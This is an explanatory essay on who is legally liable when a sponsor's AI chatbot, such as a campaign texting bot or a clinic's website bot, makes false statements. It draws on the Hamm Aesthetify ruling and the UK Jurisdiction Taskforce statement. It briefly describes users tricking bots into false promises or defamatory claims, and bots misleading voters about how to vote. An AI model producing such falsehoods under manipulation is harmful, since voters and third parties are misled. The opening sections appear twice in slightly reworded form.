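# Who answers for what a sponsor's AI model says

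## How a sponsor's model comes to say things nobody wrote

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a probable continuation of the text before it. Companies, public bodies and political campaigns now use such models to communicate with the public through online shops' chat windows, city websites and text messages sent for candidates. The organisation a model speaks for is its sponsor. Sponsors have long had to answer for their advertisements, their letters and, within limits, their employees, but a person chose the words in each case. A model composes a new reply to every question, and normally nobody at the sponsor sees the reply before the listener does.

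Some of those replies are false, and a false reply can cost the listener money, damage a third person's reputation or keep somebody from voting. Who has to answer for it depends on the kind of falsehood and the body of law. Agency, contract, consumer protection, defamation and product liability law are all relevant, and courts and legislatures developed nearly all of them with human speakers in mind. Most of the legal arguments depend on who controlled what when the model produced the words, so it helps to know how the model generates a reply.

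### The chain from sponsor to listener

Several parties usually stand between the sponsor's intentions and the words on the listener's screen.

| Party | What it controls | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Whether to use a model at all; the source material; the topics and tone; how much checking to pay for | The wording of any single reply |
| Vendor (configures the model for the sponsor and often runs it) | The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes; the document search; the filters; the logs | What the model absorbed in training |
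| Model provider (trains the underlying model and sells access to it) | The training, the built-in refusals, the terms of use, the release of new versions | The sponsor's documents and the public's questions |
| Channel (website, social platform, phone carrier or broadcaster) | Whether a message gets through | The composition of the message |
| Listener | The question, and how hard to push | Everything out of the listener's sight, including the system prompt |

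One firm can fill two rows, and a large company may do the vendor's work itself. A typical campaign product has the full chain. In June 2026 Subtext, a text-messaging company, announced IONCandidate together with aKillion, an AI firm. The campaign supplies its platform, voting record and approved messaging, aKillion turns these into a "candidate persona", and Subtext's system sends and receives the texts. The announcement describes a persona that needs "no staff training or manual oversight", though it also says that sensitive or complex conversations will be passed to a human staffer. It names no model provider, so a campaign could buy the product without learning from the announcement whose model it uses.

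The listener's row matters more than it may seem to. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a warning from Nathan Rifkin, who co-leads the progressive texting company Scale to Win, that people can lead a chatbot into "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's own voice. A sponsor will sometimes have a point in blaming the listener for a bad reply, but not when the voter asked a plain question.

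### Campaign texting in 2026

A growing number of campaigns tried AI texting during the 2026 US midterms. They gave language models approved material and instructions for engaging voters, then let them hold thousands of conversations in a single day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used it though he told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI".

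The best-documented case came earlier in the year, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political committee, hired the vendor Convos to text voters in support of Chris Taylor, who won. Convos messaged more than 1 million people and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, the Deseret News reported. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the committee's own count of over 1.1 million recipients, a little under 1% of whom responded. The committee aimed the texts at voters it had classed as undecided. Taylor's campaign told the station that it could not control what outside groups did. The committee was the sponsor, and Taylor, whose record the bot discussed, had no part in the arrangement.

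Vector Political, another vendor, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It says 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those go on for ten texts or more. That response rate is higher than the ratio of conversations to texts, possibly because one voter may get several texts. All these figures come from the companies or their clients. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026; by July it had about half that number.

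In almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whom Javaid interviewed, and the model takes over when somebody answers. The Wisconsin opener introduced "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos encourages this disclosure, and a few states require it. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, which Convos uses to "train" the bot.

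Vendors cite this restriction on source material when they explain why their bots are safe. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that general chatbots create new content while Convos relies only on its client's data. But Carroll also told Javaid that the bots respond "within 30 seconds, in any language", which a system could hardly do by choosing from a stock of finished sentences. The client's data limits what the model has to work with, but the model still writes new sentences.

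To his credit, Carroll tells campaign professionals in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* that "If AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer". He wants approved source material, records that staff can review, and a hand-off to a person when questions turn sensitive. This seems right as an ethical rule, but it also suits a vendor because it places the whole burden on the client. Whether the law places it there is a separate matter.

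### One reply, step by step

The running example is an invented Senate campaign with a texting bot. After a staffer's opening message goes out, a voter texts back to ask whether she could get a donation refunded if she changed her mind.

Before a voter's question reaches the model, the vendor's software builds a longer text around it, with the system prompt at the top. The prompt might call for short, friendly messages, answers drawn only from the campaign's documents, no legal advice, and a transfer to staff when a voter gets angry. These instructions are written in ordinary language. The model's output usually follows them, and in good models very reliably, but nothing in the program forces it to. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a consumer-help chatbot instructed to admit ignorance whenever a question fell outside its documents, and still counts hallucination, the fluent production of false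 statements, as a major concern.

The software then searches the campaign's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the closest matches to the same text, along with the conversation so far. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In newer systems, the model chooses what to look up. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tests a customer-support agent of this type, which can search the customer's records as well as shared documents. One of its tools returns a reply template with the outcome and the deadlines, and the agent quotes the template verbatim. This supplies fixed, human-written text where an invented deadline could do harm. Our campaign could have used a template for its refund rules, but it did not.

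To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick often involves some chance, so two voters who ask the same question may get different answers. No step in this process checks the text against the campaign's documents. The documents influence the reply only because their presence in the input makes some words more likely than others.

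An output filter may then check the reply. A simple filter blocks a list of words, while a more careful one splits the reply into single factual claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies whether to delete the claims that fail, replace them with source text, or rewrite them. Such checks help, but a model that does the checking can also be wrong. And a filter that compares replies only with the documents will pass a reply that accurately repeats an outdated document.

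Finally, the software sends the message to the carrier, which delivers it to the voter's phone. Staff can read the log afterwards, but they can't read each message before it goes out, because thousands of conversations run at once and replies are due in seconds.

### False statements from true documents

Suppose that every document in the campaign's folder is accurate. In the course of the conversation, the bot nevertheless sends the voter three false statements:

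- donations are refundable for 60 days (the refund claim);
- a court has convicted the opponent of fraud (the conviction claim);
- voters can cast their votes by text (the text-voting claim).

The refund claim comes from a compliance page in the folder, where the campaign promises to return, within 60 days, any part of a donation above the legal limit. The reply kept the 60 days but left out the condition that the donation exceed the limit. It also turned the campaign's deadline for paying into the donor's deadline for asking. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) has a category for this kind of failure, "misuse of retrieved results", in which the relevant text is available but the reply mismatches it or adds to it. Invented rules and timelines fall under a separate category, factual hallucination.

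Slips like this seem to be much more common when several rules apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 replies from one company's deployed chatbots:

| Policies that bear on the question | Replies | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

That is 174 wrong replies in 1,000, and nearly four-fifths of them came from questions to which several policies were relevant. The figures come from one company, and "wrong" covers more than invented answers, so I would not apply the percentages to campaigns.

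## How a sponsor's model comes to say things nobody wrote

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a probable continuation of the text before it. Companies, public bodies and political campaigns now use these models to communicate with the public, for example in an online shop's chat window, on a city's website, or in text messages sent for a candidate. The organisation a model speaks for is its sponsor. Sponsors have long had to answer for their advertisements, their letters and, within limits, their employees, but in each case a person chose the words. A model generates a new reply to each question, and normally nobody at the sponsor sees the reply before the person who asked does.

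Some of those replies are false, and a false reply can cost the listener money, damage a third person's reputation or keep somebody from voting. Who answers for it depends on the kind of falsehood and the body of law. Agency, contract, consumer protection, defamation and product liability law can all apply, and courts and legislatures developed nearly all of them with human speakers in mind. Many of the legal arguments depend on who controlled what when the model produced its reply, so it helps to know how a model produces one.

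### The chain from sponsor to listener

Several parties usually stand between the sponsor's intentions and the words on the listener's screen.

| Party | What it controls | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Whether to use a model at all; the source material; the topics and tone; how much checking to pay for | The wording of any single reply |
| Vendor (configures the model for the sponsor and often runs it) | The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes; the document search; the filters; the logs | What the model absorbed in training |
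| Model provider (trains the underlying model and sells access to it) | The training, the built-in refusals, the terms of use, the release of new versions | The sponsor's documents and the public's questions |
| Channel (website, social platform, phone carrier or broadcaster) | Whether a message gets through | The composition of the message |
| Listener | The question, and how hard to push | Everything out of the listener's sight, including the system prompt |

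One firm can fill two roles, and a large company may do the vendor's work itself. In June 2026 the text-messaging company Subtext and the AI firm aKillion announced a campaign product called IONCandidate. The campaign supplies its platform, voting record and approved messaging, aKillion turns these into a "candidate persona", and Subtext's system carries the texts. The announcement advertises a persona that needs "no staff training or manual oversight", but it also promises to pass sensitive or complex conversations to a human staffer. It doesn't name the model provider, so a campaign can't learn from it whose model would speak for its candidate.

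The listener's part matters more than it may seem to. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports a warning from Nathan Rifkin, who co-leads the progressive texting company Scale to Win, that people can lead a chatbot into "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's own voice. A sponsor can sometimes fairly blame the listener for a bad reply, but not when the listener asked a plain question.

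### Campaign texting in 2026

A growing number of campaigns tried AI texting during the 2026 US midterms. They gave language models approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and could hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

Earlier in the year, Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political committee, hired the vendor Convos to text voters in support of Chris Taylor, who won Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. Convos messaged more than 1 million people and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, the Deseret News reported. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the committee's own count of over 1.1 million recipients, of whom a little under 1% responded. The committee aimed the texts at voters it had classed as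 undecided. Taylor's campaign told the station that it could not control what outside groups did. The committee was the sponsor, and Taylor, whose record the bot discussed, was not in the chain from sponsor to bot.

Vector Political, another vendor, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It says 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more. The number of conversations looks low for that response rate, possibly because one voter may get several texts. All these figures come from the companies or their clients. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026; by July it had about half that many.

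Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whom Javaid interviewed, says a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over when somebody answers. The Wisconsin opener introduced "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos encourages this kind of disclosure, and a few states require it. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, and Convos uses them to "train" the bot.

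Convos's bot writes new sentences, even though its client's data limits what the model has to work with. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, distinguished it from general chatbots by telling Wisconsin Public Radio that they create new content while Convos relies only on its client's data. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Carroll also told Javaid that the bots respond "within 30 seconds, in any language", and a system that can do so is hardly choosing from a stock of finished sentences.

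Carroll is more direct when he writes for campaign professionals. In Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, he argues that "If AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer." He wants approved source material, records that staff can review, and a hand-off to a person when questions turn sensitive. This seems right as an ethical rule, though it also suits a vendor because it places the burden on the client. Whether the law places it there is a separate question.

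### One reply, step by step

The running example is an invented Senate campaign with a texting bot. After a staffer's opening message goes out, a voter texts back to ask whether she could get a donation refunded if she changed her mind.

Before a voter's question reaches the model, the vendor's software builds a longer text around it, with the system prompt at the top. The prompt might call for short, friendly messages, answers drawn only from the campaign's documents, no legal advice, and a transfer to staff if the voter gets angry. These instructions are written in ordinary language, and the model's output usually follows them, but nothing in the program forces it to. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a consumer-help chatbot that was instructed to admit ignorance whenever a question fell outside its documents, but the paper still counts hallucination, the fluent production of false statements,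 as a major concern.

The software then searches the campaign's documents for passages that resemble the question and pastes the closest matches into the same text, along with the conversation so far. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In some systems the model itself picks what to look up. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tests a customer-support agent that does this, using the customer's records as well as shared documents. One of its tools returns a reply template with the outcome and the deadlines, and the agent quotes it verbatim, so the text is fixed where an invented deadline would do harm. The Senate campaign did not do the same with its refund rules, though it could have.

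To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. The pick often involves some chance, so two voters who ask the same question may get different answers. Nothing in this process checks the reply against the campaign's documents. The documents affect the reply only because including them in the input makes some words more likely than others.

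The reply may then go through an output filter. A crude filter blocks a list of words, while a more careful one splits the reply into single factual claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies whether to delete the claims that fail, replace them with source text, or rewrite them. Such checks help, but when a model does the checking, it can also be wrong. A filter that compares replies only with the documents will also pass a reply that accurately repeats an outdated document.

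Finally the software passes the message to the carrier, which delivers it to the voter's phone. Staff can read the log afterwards, but with thousands of conversations running at once and replies due in seconds, they can't realistically read each message before it goes out.

### False statements from true documents

Suppose that every document in the campaign's folder is accurate. In the course of the conversation, the bot nevertheless sends the voter three false statements:

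- donations are refundable for 60 days (the refund claim);
- a court has convicted the opponent of fraud (the conviction claim);
- voters can cast their votes by text (the text-voting claim).

The refund claim came from an ordinary compliance page in the folder, on which the campaign promises to return, within 60 days, any part of a donation above the legal limit. The reply repeated the 60 days but left out the condition about the legal limit. It also presented the campaign's deadline for paying a refund as the donor's deadline for requesting one. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) classes this kind of failure as "misuse of retrieved results", in which the relevant text is available but the reply mismatches it or adds to it.

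Slips like this seem to be much more common when several rules apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 replies from one company's deployed chatbots:

| Policies that bear on the question | Replies | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

That makes 174 wrong replies in 1,000, and nearly four-fifths of them were to questions that involved several policies. These figures come from one company, and "wrong" covers more than invented answers, so the percentages may not carry over to campaigns. The tendency to fail on such questions probably does, because a question about a donation can involve contribution limits, the payment processor's terms and the campaign's own promises. The researchers also sent 30 test questions, based on published rules, to each of three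 live municipal chatbots, which failed on some of them too.

The reply produced the conviction claim by combining two accurate documents. One mentions that the opponent co-founded a building firm, and the other is a news report that a court convicted the firm's later finance director of fraud. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a German law firm's account of a Munich case, explains that generated text can combine fragments from unrelated sources. The result is grammatical, so readers can't tell from the wording that anything is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes other ways a reply can be false despite retrieval. The passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, they may contradict one another, or the crucial line may be in the middle of a long input, where models tend to miss it.

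A flyer that invites people to text the word VOTE to find their polling place can be enough to produce the text-voting claim. But the folder might contain nothing about voting methods, and then the model would answer from what it learned in training. It can do this even when it has been given the right passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which leading models frequently ignored retrieved text that conflicted with their training. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots also get voting facts wrong, and that millions of Americans use them for election information.

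Once the bot sends a false statement, the software feeds it back in with the next question as part of the conversation. *SoK* describes errors that compound in this way in systems that retrieve and generate in several rounds, and a long text thread has the same structure. A voter who asks how to vote by text may well get false instructions.

It is hard to tell how often any of this happens in campaign texting, because Convos, Vector Political and Subtext release figures on messages, replies and donations but not on mistakes. Evidence from other fields points to a real but variable rate. *SoK* cites earlier tests in which legal research tools with retrieval gave false answers in up to 33% of cases, despite their vendors' assurances. Better models have come out since, but *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) still treats claims that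 contradict the supplied evidence as a problem.

Later sections cover the refund claim under contract and consumer law, the conviction claim under defamation law, and the text-voting claim under the rules on false statements about elections.

### What a claimant can ask for, and what the claimant must prove

An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or, occasionally, to do something. It applies to future conduct, and the person seeking it need not have lost any money. The opponent in the example would probably want one first, to keep the conviction claim from reaching more phones. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that a German court issued one in May 2026 against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had credited its doctors with titles they did not hold.

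Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another, usually to compensate for a loss, so the claimant generally has to show the loss and its cause. The donor who gave $50 because she believed she could get it back has a small loss. A regulator's fine goes to the state and punishes a breach of a rule, and the regulator can often impose it without identifying anyone who lost anything. This matters for bots because their errors may reach many people while costing each of them very little.

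In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the sponsor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the event happened and caused the harm, even if the sponsor took care. Suppose the campaign had tested its bot on a thousand questions about refunds and found no mistakes. That test could be its best evidence against a negligence claim, but it would not help under strict liability.

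## Whose statement it is: attribution and agency law

Every claim against a sponsor over its chatbot's words depends on attribution, the legal step that treats those words as the sponsor's own. Nobody disputes attribution for a printed leaflet, but a sponsor can dispute it for a chatbot because no person chose the words. The German clinic whose bot gave its doctors false titles did so on nearly every ground available, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm answered its arguments at length in its judgment of 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25).

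### The clinic's chatbot

Aesthetify GmbH, a company in Recklinghausen, sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Neither has completed the further training required for the German title *Facharzt* (specialist) in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the company's website never claimed otherwise. The website's chatbot answered visitors' questions and offered them appointments.

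On 3 April 2025 someone asked the bot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. The next question was which specialist title they held, and the bot answered that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The third was whether they were specialists, and it answered that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. All three replies ended by offering an appointment. Neither man holds the first title, which is a real one, and the other two don't exist.

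A week later, a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter asking for €260 for its costs and a signed promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it. Aesthetify switched the bot off at once and then had it changed. A new prompt instruction told the bot to answer neutrally any question containing the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter suppressed that word in its replies. The company admitted that the statements were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it neither signed nor paid. The association sued under Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which forbids misleading commercial conduct, including false information about a trader's qualifications.

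To win, the association had to show that the bot's replies were Aesthetify's own conduct. The company mainly argued that the bot acted autonomously. It said the bot calculated probabilities within a set framework and nobody steered individual replies, so no human decision lay behind them. It also said nobody could tell whether the errors came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these.

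The court accepted that nobody had decided on these particular replies, but it found a human decision earlier, when Aesthetify and its IT contractor put this bot, in this configuration, on the website. Conduct under the Act includes what a business does by technical means. On this point the judges relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which treated the output of an online contract generator as the act of the company behind it. The Hamm judges conceded that the generator assembled clauses people had written in advance, while the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought the difference unimportant because in both cases the software handled the user's request without human involvement.

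The court attributed the bot's replies to Aesthetify because the company was responsible for running the bot and had decisive influence over how it communicated with patients. As evidence of that influence, the court noted that the company easily stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a keyword filter after it received the warning letter. According to the law firm Härting, for a reply to be attributed to a business, the business must be responsible for the technical tool and able to exert enough influence over it.

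Aesthetify also argued that an outside vendor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the bot, and had trained it only on the company's web texts and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors. The vendor's role was no defence, because under the Act a business is responsible for the contractors it employs. According to the summary of the ruling in CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would be responsible even if its bot had used only correct data. The same argument would fail for the Senate campaign in the running example, whose documents are all accurate.

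Aesthetify also argued that it had no duty to prevent false answers on this point because it had no reason to expect them. The court replied that such a duty concerns businesses that enable other people to break the law, such as the operator of an online marketplace with dishonest sellers. A chatbot is not another person, so Aesthetify was liable for its own infringement. The company also could not rely on a 2013 decision about a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, because that decision applied a type of liability for contributing to an infringement that German courts no longer use in unfair competition cases.

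The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under its own test. People considering cosmetic procedures want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the press has reported on botched procedures for years. The company evidently knew this, since its website advertised the specialist titles of other current and former doctors there. A careful business would have expected the question and realised that the bot might hallucinate an answer. It could also have fixed the bot as easily before launch as afterwards. The court did not accept that consumers generally know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. It thought that many people trust a machine's answer more readily than a person's.

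The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing its directors by the three titles and to pay the €260. The repair did not save the company from the injunction, because in German law a business normally removes the risk of repetition only by signing a promise with a penalty attached. The repair also served as evidence against Aesthetify on the question of control. The court could issue the injunction without finding fault, but it would have to find fault to impose a fine, which can reach €250,000 for each culpable breach of the order.

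The judges did not decide whether a business must also answer for replies that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the three questions in this case were neither slanted nor leading. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of a chatbot's false statements raises new legal questions. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS.

Blocking one word after a complaint shows that a business can close off a topic, but not that it could have known beforehand which topics to close off. The filter also kept the bot from mentioning the genuine specialists on the staff. If control means only the power to add a filter later, almost every sponsor has it and almost no sponsor is excused under the test. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the ruling, together with a Canadian decision against Air Canada, as a sign that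 courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their website chatbots say. (The article describes the two doctors as liable, but the defendant was their company.) That description of the courts is fair for injunctions like this one. The court's fallback reasoning is less severe, because it depends on the question being one that any beauty clinic should have foreseen.

Even a loose control test separates sponsors from bystanders. Defend Our Courts, the committee behind the Wisconsin texts, hired the vendor and could have had the bot changed, while Chris Taylor, the candidate the bot discussed, could not. Under the Hamm reasoning, the bot's words would therefore be the committee's and not Taylor's. But that reasoning would have to apply without the support of the German Act, which covers only commercial conduct.

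### Why a model is not an agent

Agency law is an older set of common-law rules for making one party answer for what another does. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal shows that the agent may act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Engineers use "AI agent" in a different sense, for software that carries out tasks by itself.

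Suppose the Senate campaign had employed a staffer to answer the texts, and the staffer had told the donor she could get her money back within 60 days. Three doctrines might make the campaign responsible for that statement.

- **Actual authority.** The staffer has it if, judging reasonably by what the campaign has told them, they believe that the campaign wants them to do this. An instruction to answer refund questions would normally be enough. An instruction never to discuss refunds would rule it out.
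- **Apparent authority.** The donor must believe that the staffer may speak for the campaign, the belief must be reasonable, and it must go back to something that the campaign itself did, such as giving the staffer the campaign's number to text from. A private instruction that the donor could not have known about makes no difference.
- **Vicarious liability.** Here the issue is a wrong, not a power to make deals. The staffer must be an employee, or in English law somebody in a position much like one, must commit a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation), and must do so in the course of the job. The campaign is then liable however carefully it chose and trained the staffer.

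Authority matters mostly for promises, which raise separate questions about when the sponsor must honour them. Vicarious liability matters for false statements that harm someone.

A language model doesn't meet the threshold requirements for any of the three. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that a legal agency relationship needs consent, fiduciary duties (an agent's duties of loyalty to the principal) and a shared understanding between two legal persons. A model has no legal personality, so it can't consent in the required sense or owe anybody loyalty. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it treats AI systems as objects, not as holders of rights and duties. They add that the law normally traces an object's effects back to some person, as when a dog's owner is held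 responsible for what the dog does.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed the same problem for English law in its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges as Master of the Rolls. The statement sets out how its drafters, mostly barristers, think existing law applies to harm that nobody set out to cause. It does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it leaves aside contract formation and the use of AI by public authorities, so a city with a faulty chatbot can take only indirect guidance from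 it.

The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya explains that vicarious liability passes on the liability of another legal person, and an AI tool has none to pass on. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who does wrong while using AI, which could matter a good deal for chatbots. If a campaign staffer carelessly leaves last year's refund rules in the chatbot's document folder, that carelessness may be a tort, and the campaign would then be vicariously liable in the ordinary way.

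The final version of the statement adds a stricter basis for liability, the non-delegable duty, which a party cannot shed by handing the work to somebody else. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, repeat the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, although it may try to recover part of the damages from the developer. Such duties are rare. They may arise in hospitals, schools, care homes and prisons, so one might cover a hospital's chatbot but almost certainly not a campaign's texting bot.

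Unlike the model, the vendor can be an agent in the strict sense, because it is a company and can agree to act for another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in July 2024 allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. That claim was against the vendor, but a claim to hold a sponsor responsible for its vendor would also start from a finding that the vendor was the sponsor's agent.

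### Holding out and adopting a chatbot's words

A claimant may find no careless employee or vendor and have only the false reply to rely on. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce found no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The Taskforce thinks a court could still connect the reply to a sponsor if the sponsor held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, represented expressly or by implication that the chatbot's statements are correct, or adopted the particular statement after the chatbot produced it.

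Holding out will usually be the easiest to prove. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce expects that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's own website as made by or for the business, because a business may imply that it has authorised what appears there. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about its truth, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A campaign that texts from its own number as a "candidate persona" is in a very different position, because it has deliberately made the bot sound like the candidate.

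Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise organisations to tell users that a chatbot's output may be wrong and that its views are not those of the organisation. This is sensible for an internal research tool, but I doubt it would do much for a campaign, because a bot that speaks in the candidate's name contradicts its purpose if it denies speaking for the candidate.

Adoption happens after the model has made a statement. If a staffer finds the conviction claim in the log and posts it on the campaign's page, the campaign has made it a human statement. It is less clear what happens if the staffer reads the false reply and leaves it uncorrected. The Taskforce's view is that adoption depends on the facts of each case. A campaign that reviews its logs can correct errors, but it also creates a record of when it learned of them.

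The Taskforce's approach resembles apparent authority because it starts from what the sponsor led the listener to believe, whereas the Hamm court started from the sponsor's control over the machine. The two approaches should lead to the same result in most cases. But control would have been an awkward basis for the Taskforce's test, because the Taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology, and that autonomy includes the user's limited ability to control the output. A test based on the listener's impressions avoids this problem.

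In Hamm, attribution plus a misleading statement was enough for an injunction, but an English claimant who wants damages for negligence must also show carelessness. The Taskforce would look for it in human decisions about design, testing and deployment more than in the reply itself. Deceit is harder still to prove, because even if the bot's words count as the campaign's, that doesn't show that the campaign had the required state of mind. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the requirement that the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and meant somebody to believe it.

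### The disobedient bot and the manipulated one

There are two competing theories for filling the gap that agency law leaves. The first treats the model as the sponsor's *instrument*, like a printing press or the contract generator in the German precedent, so whatever it produces is the sponsor's own act. A comment in the Restatement of Agency takes this view, treating computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. The second theory applies agency rules *by analogy*, so the sponsor owes whatever it would owe if a human representative had written the same words. Jasper Wong argues in Counsel magazine that the principles for humans should apply equally to machines, although he is discussing the duty of care for careless misstatements, not agency.

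Mukherjee and Chang recall an ugly precedent for the analogy in Roman slavery. Enslaved people had no legal personality, yet their masters were liable for the business they transacted. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable in full. If he had not ordered it, but it concerned a fund he had let the slave manage, he was liable only up to the value of the fund. So a legal system can apply something like agency to an actor with no legal personality, and can adjust liability to the authority given.

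The theories are easiest to compare on hard cases. Here are four from the Senate campaign, whose system prompt forbids legal advice:

| What happens | Model as instrument | Agency rules by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The bot tells a voter that she can vote by text | The campaign's statement | No actual authority, but apparent authority, since the voter cannot see the prompt |
| The bot recommends a dose of heart medicine | Still the campaign's statement | Probably nobody's authority: few people would reasonably think that a campaign speaks on medicine |
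| A user tricks the bot into promising him $1,000 and demands the money | Unclear; Hamm left this open | The user fails, because he did not believe in the promise |
| A user tricks the bot into repeating the conviction claim and posts a screenshot; the opponent sues | Unclear; arguably the user was wielding the tool | The campaign may well be liable, as it could be for a staffer whom a prankster had fooled |

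The theories agree on plain disobedience, because the law has never excused employers merely for giving the right orders. In 1862 an English court held an omnibus company liable for a driver who had obstructed a rival's omnibus, which the company had expressly forbidden. A system prompt that forbids legal advice would carry about as much weight as the company's rule did. It might show that the sponsor took care, which matters for negligence, but the bot's reply would still be the sponsor's.

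The medicine example shows how the analogy and the instrument theory differ. The analogy covers only what a listener could reasonably take the sponsor to be speaking about. The instrument theory has no built-in limit, so it must take one from another part of the law, usually foreseeability. The Taskforce does this. Freshfields quotes it as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

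Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Blycha and colleagues argue that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about, so an AI's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and not a reason to deny it. I find this persuasive for the text-voting claim, because anyone who sets a model to answer voters' questions should expect some wrong answers about voting. For the heart medicine, the argument works only if "wrong answers about anything" is a kind of harm, and by that standard everything a chatbot says would be foreseeable.

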